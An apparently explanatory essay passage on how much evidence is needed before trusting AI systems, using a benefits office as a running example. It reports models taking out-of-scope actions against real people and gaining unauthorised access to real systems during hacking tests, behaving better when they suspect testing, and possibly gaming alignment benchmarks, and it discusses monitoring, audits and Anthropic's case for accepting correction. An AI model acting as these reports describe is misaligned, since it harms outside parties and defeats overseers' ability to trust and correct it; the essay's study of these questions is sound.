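A model can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm but was serious.

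Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was a particularly clear case. In the benefits office, an agent with this fault might assume that a suspiciously tidy claim was invented and refuse it without regard to whether the refusal was correct.

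Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad conduct in a test as important evidence, even if the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated. Good conduct is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement may come from better training, which would also protect people outside the laboratory, or from awareness of being tested, which would produce the same test results without that protection.

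### A low risk and an inadequate proof

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if something went wrong. One limitation it lists is that the models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

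METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the success of alignment training or safeguards. Limited capabilities are no evidence that the models are aligned, and the risk may not stay low if the models become more capable.

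Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Both conclusions can be right, because a best guess requires much less proof than confidently ruling something out.

They were also not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden flaw. If their tests would catch such a flaw 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If the tests would catch it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers it to about 8%, so the assessors have learned little.

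The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing from the review. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier report, about whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could automate research and so cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have rejected the conclusion without other evidence, including its own tests. One fault was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". A developer can therefore be right about its system and still not have met its burden of proof, just as a supplier can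 offer the benefits office a good system with a bad trial.

### Why Anthropic's constitution puts oversight first

Anthropic trains its general-access Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and published a new version in January 2026. The constitution says that when aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, ahead of ethics. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development.

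Ranking oversight above ethics sounds strange, since it seems to ask a good model to accept orders it thinks are wrong. The constitution's reason is that present models may be mistaken or have flawed values, and neither the models nor their makers can reliably tell. As an argument about the burden of proof, it goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can yet verify that a model's values are good, and the model's own confidence in them doesn't settle it.
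2. If its values are good and it accepts correction, people lose only the extra good it would have done by acting alone.
3. If its values are bad and it accepts correction, people can retrain it or switch it off when they notice.
4. If its values are bad and it resists correction, the harm may be enormous and permanent.
5. So a model should accept correction until someone shows that its values can be trusted without it.

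This is Ullmann-Margalit's second kind of justification, in which a presumption is reasonable because its errors do less harm. In the threshold formula, *L* is so much larger than *G* that a model should remain open to correction even if it is very probably good.

The constitution's presumption is narrower than default trust in people. It would allow a Claude model to decide every disability claim, as long as the office could inspect its decisions, correct it and stop it. The presumption rests on the need for a way to recover if the model turns out to be worse than it seemed, not on people having better judgement than the model.

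Meeting this burden of proof requires evidence other than the model's own arguments. A model with subtly bad values could rate its own case for independence as sound, and the people who read it could be convinced too.

Step 2 is the most doubtful. If the people in charge are cruel or incompetent, a good model that accepts their correction may help them do harm. The constitution protects only "appropriate" oversight, which presumably excludes some of these cases, but for now Anthropic, which also sells the model, largely decides what is appropriate. A claimant whose benefits depend on Claude has no say in how Anthropic oversees it, so a legislature would still need to give the benefits office, its regulator or a court the power to intervene.

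### What would discharge the burden

The constitution limits its presumption to the present phase, which implies that evidence could one day overturn it, but nobody has agreed on what that evidence would be. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from AI, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Without an agreed test, the presumption could become a veto, as it does when a benefits office keeps asking for one more trial.

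One useful kind of evidence would show that a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects it is being tested. Researchers can look for the internal activity that accompanies this suspicion, suppress it, and run the same cases again. If serious misconduct rises from 1 case in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the ordinary tests were misleading, but if the rate stays the same, they become more believable. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this work, and that without it governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Even with access, researchers may suppress only part of the suspicion or disturb something else in the model.

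A developer could also measure how good its auditors are. It could train ten models to have hidden flaws, mix them with ten sound ones, and ask the auditors to find the flawed ones. The results would help show whether 2% or 8% is the right figure for a clean audit in the earlier example. But flaws that arise by accident may not be as easy to find as flaws that someone planted.

The Institute for Security and Technology wants less weight on pre-release tests and more on staged use, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. California takes a similar approach to driverless cars. This approach suits failures that happen often enough for someone to notice. It is weaker against a model that behaves well until it gets an unusual opportunity, because that opportunity might not come for years.

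Searching old records can find misconduct that nobody noticed at the time, if the search covers the right records. Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. That result is reassuring about this kind of incident, but the first search would also have seemed reassuring before the fourth case was found.

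Outsiders also need to see enough evidence to dispute an assessment. In a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had much more access than in October. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public having to trust METR's judgement. A regulator with access to the full evidence could check that judgement without making the evidence public.

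An office can let a model take actions that people check and can undo, such as granting routine claims, without waiting for proof that the model's values are good in general. The office can ask for stronger evidence before letting the model stop someone's payments or change its own instructions.

### People are watched too

People also behave better when they're being watched. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* makes this comparison when discussing an earlier Claude model that was good at recognising tests, and reports that Anthropic's researchers didn't consider the model's behaviour malicious. An office that rejects a system because it may perform better in tests than in use should ask whether the caseworkers in its human baseline also knew they were being checked.

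The comparison with human staff has limits. A hundred caseworkers won't all relax in the same way on the same day, and their managers have long experience of how people behave when unwatched, which no one has with a model released last month. But researchers can examine a model's internal activity, which a manager can't do with a caseworker. If their methods improve, officials may eventually have better evidence about how a model behaves unwatched than they have ever had about their staff.

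Delaying adoption harms people here too. An AI agent that makes 2,000 fewer mistakes a year on benefits claims could help claimants long before anyone settles how to verify its values. This is a strong reason to let AI do work that people can check. It is not much of a reason to give up the power to correct the AI, because keeping that power does claimants very little harm in ordinary use.

A harder objection to answer is that people may keep a decision in name while losing the ability to follow it. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes OpenAI head Sam Altman telling the UN Security Council that autonomous systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a future in which nobody understands finance, politics or science. A minister who signs a 4,000-page benefits plan that only an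 AI could have written is in much the same position as a reviewer who approves a claim every few seconds.

The minister could insist on a simpler plan that her officials can explain. If that plan led to 500 more wrongful refusals a year than the complicated one, the legislature would at least know how much harm came from keeping human control, and could decide whether to accept it. She could also judge the complicated plan by its results, if someone measures them independently. Neither remedy works when the decision can't be undone and its results take decades to appear.

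### One task or a whole society

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about how much decision-making power to give *superintelligent* AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, 2026). Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI.

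According to Mills, supporters of handing control to AI argue that refusing to do so becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases demonstrably better than any person. They compare it with driverless cars, which they say people should use once statistics show that they are safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman also defended people's control over their future.

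Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro reports that Amodei accused Axios of blurring the difference between AI governing a society and AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Mills had included one of those remarks that supports his denial, in which Amodei said that people will want to keep control of many decisions even if AI would make better ones.

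Amodei is right to set a different burden of proof for giving an AI a task than for letting it run a society, because the argument for driverless cars applies only to tasks. People agree that fewer injuries are better, human drivers provide a baseline, and an outside regulator can take the car off the freeway within a week. No similar trial could show that an AI governs better than people do, because citizens disagree about what good government is, and there may be nobody left with the power to remove the AI if it governs badly. A perfect record at driving or diagnosis would not help, since it is evidence about other tasks.

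In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an AI has been given a task or authority over a society. Mills cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei described one possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. Benefits offices already do the task of distributing money, but deciding what deserves a reward is a political choice. If a legislature says who qualifies for disability benefit and an AI applies the rule, the legislature has delegated a task. If the AI also decides what counts as a disability, it has some authority over the society, even if it sends claimants the same letters.

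Authority can also shift without anyone deciding to transfer it. Amodei worries about AI building new generations of AI with too little supervision, because capabilities could then advance faster than people can control or adapt to them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The benefits office would run a similar risk if it let the system write the tests for its replacement. Each new version might pass, and after a few years nobody on the staff would know what the tests measured.
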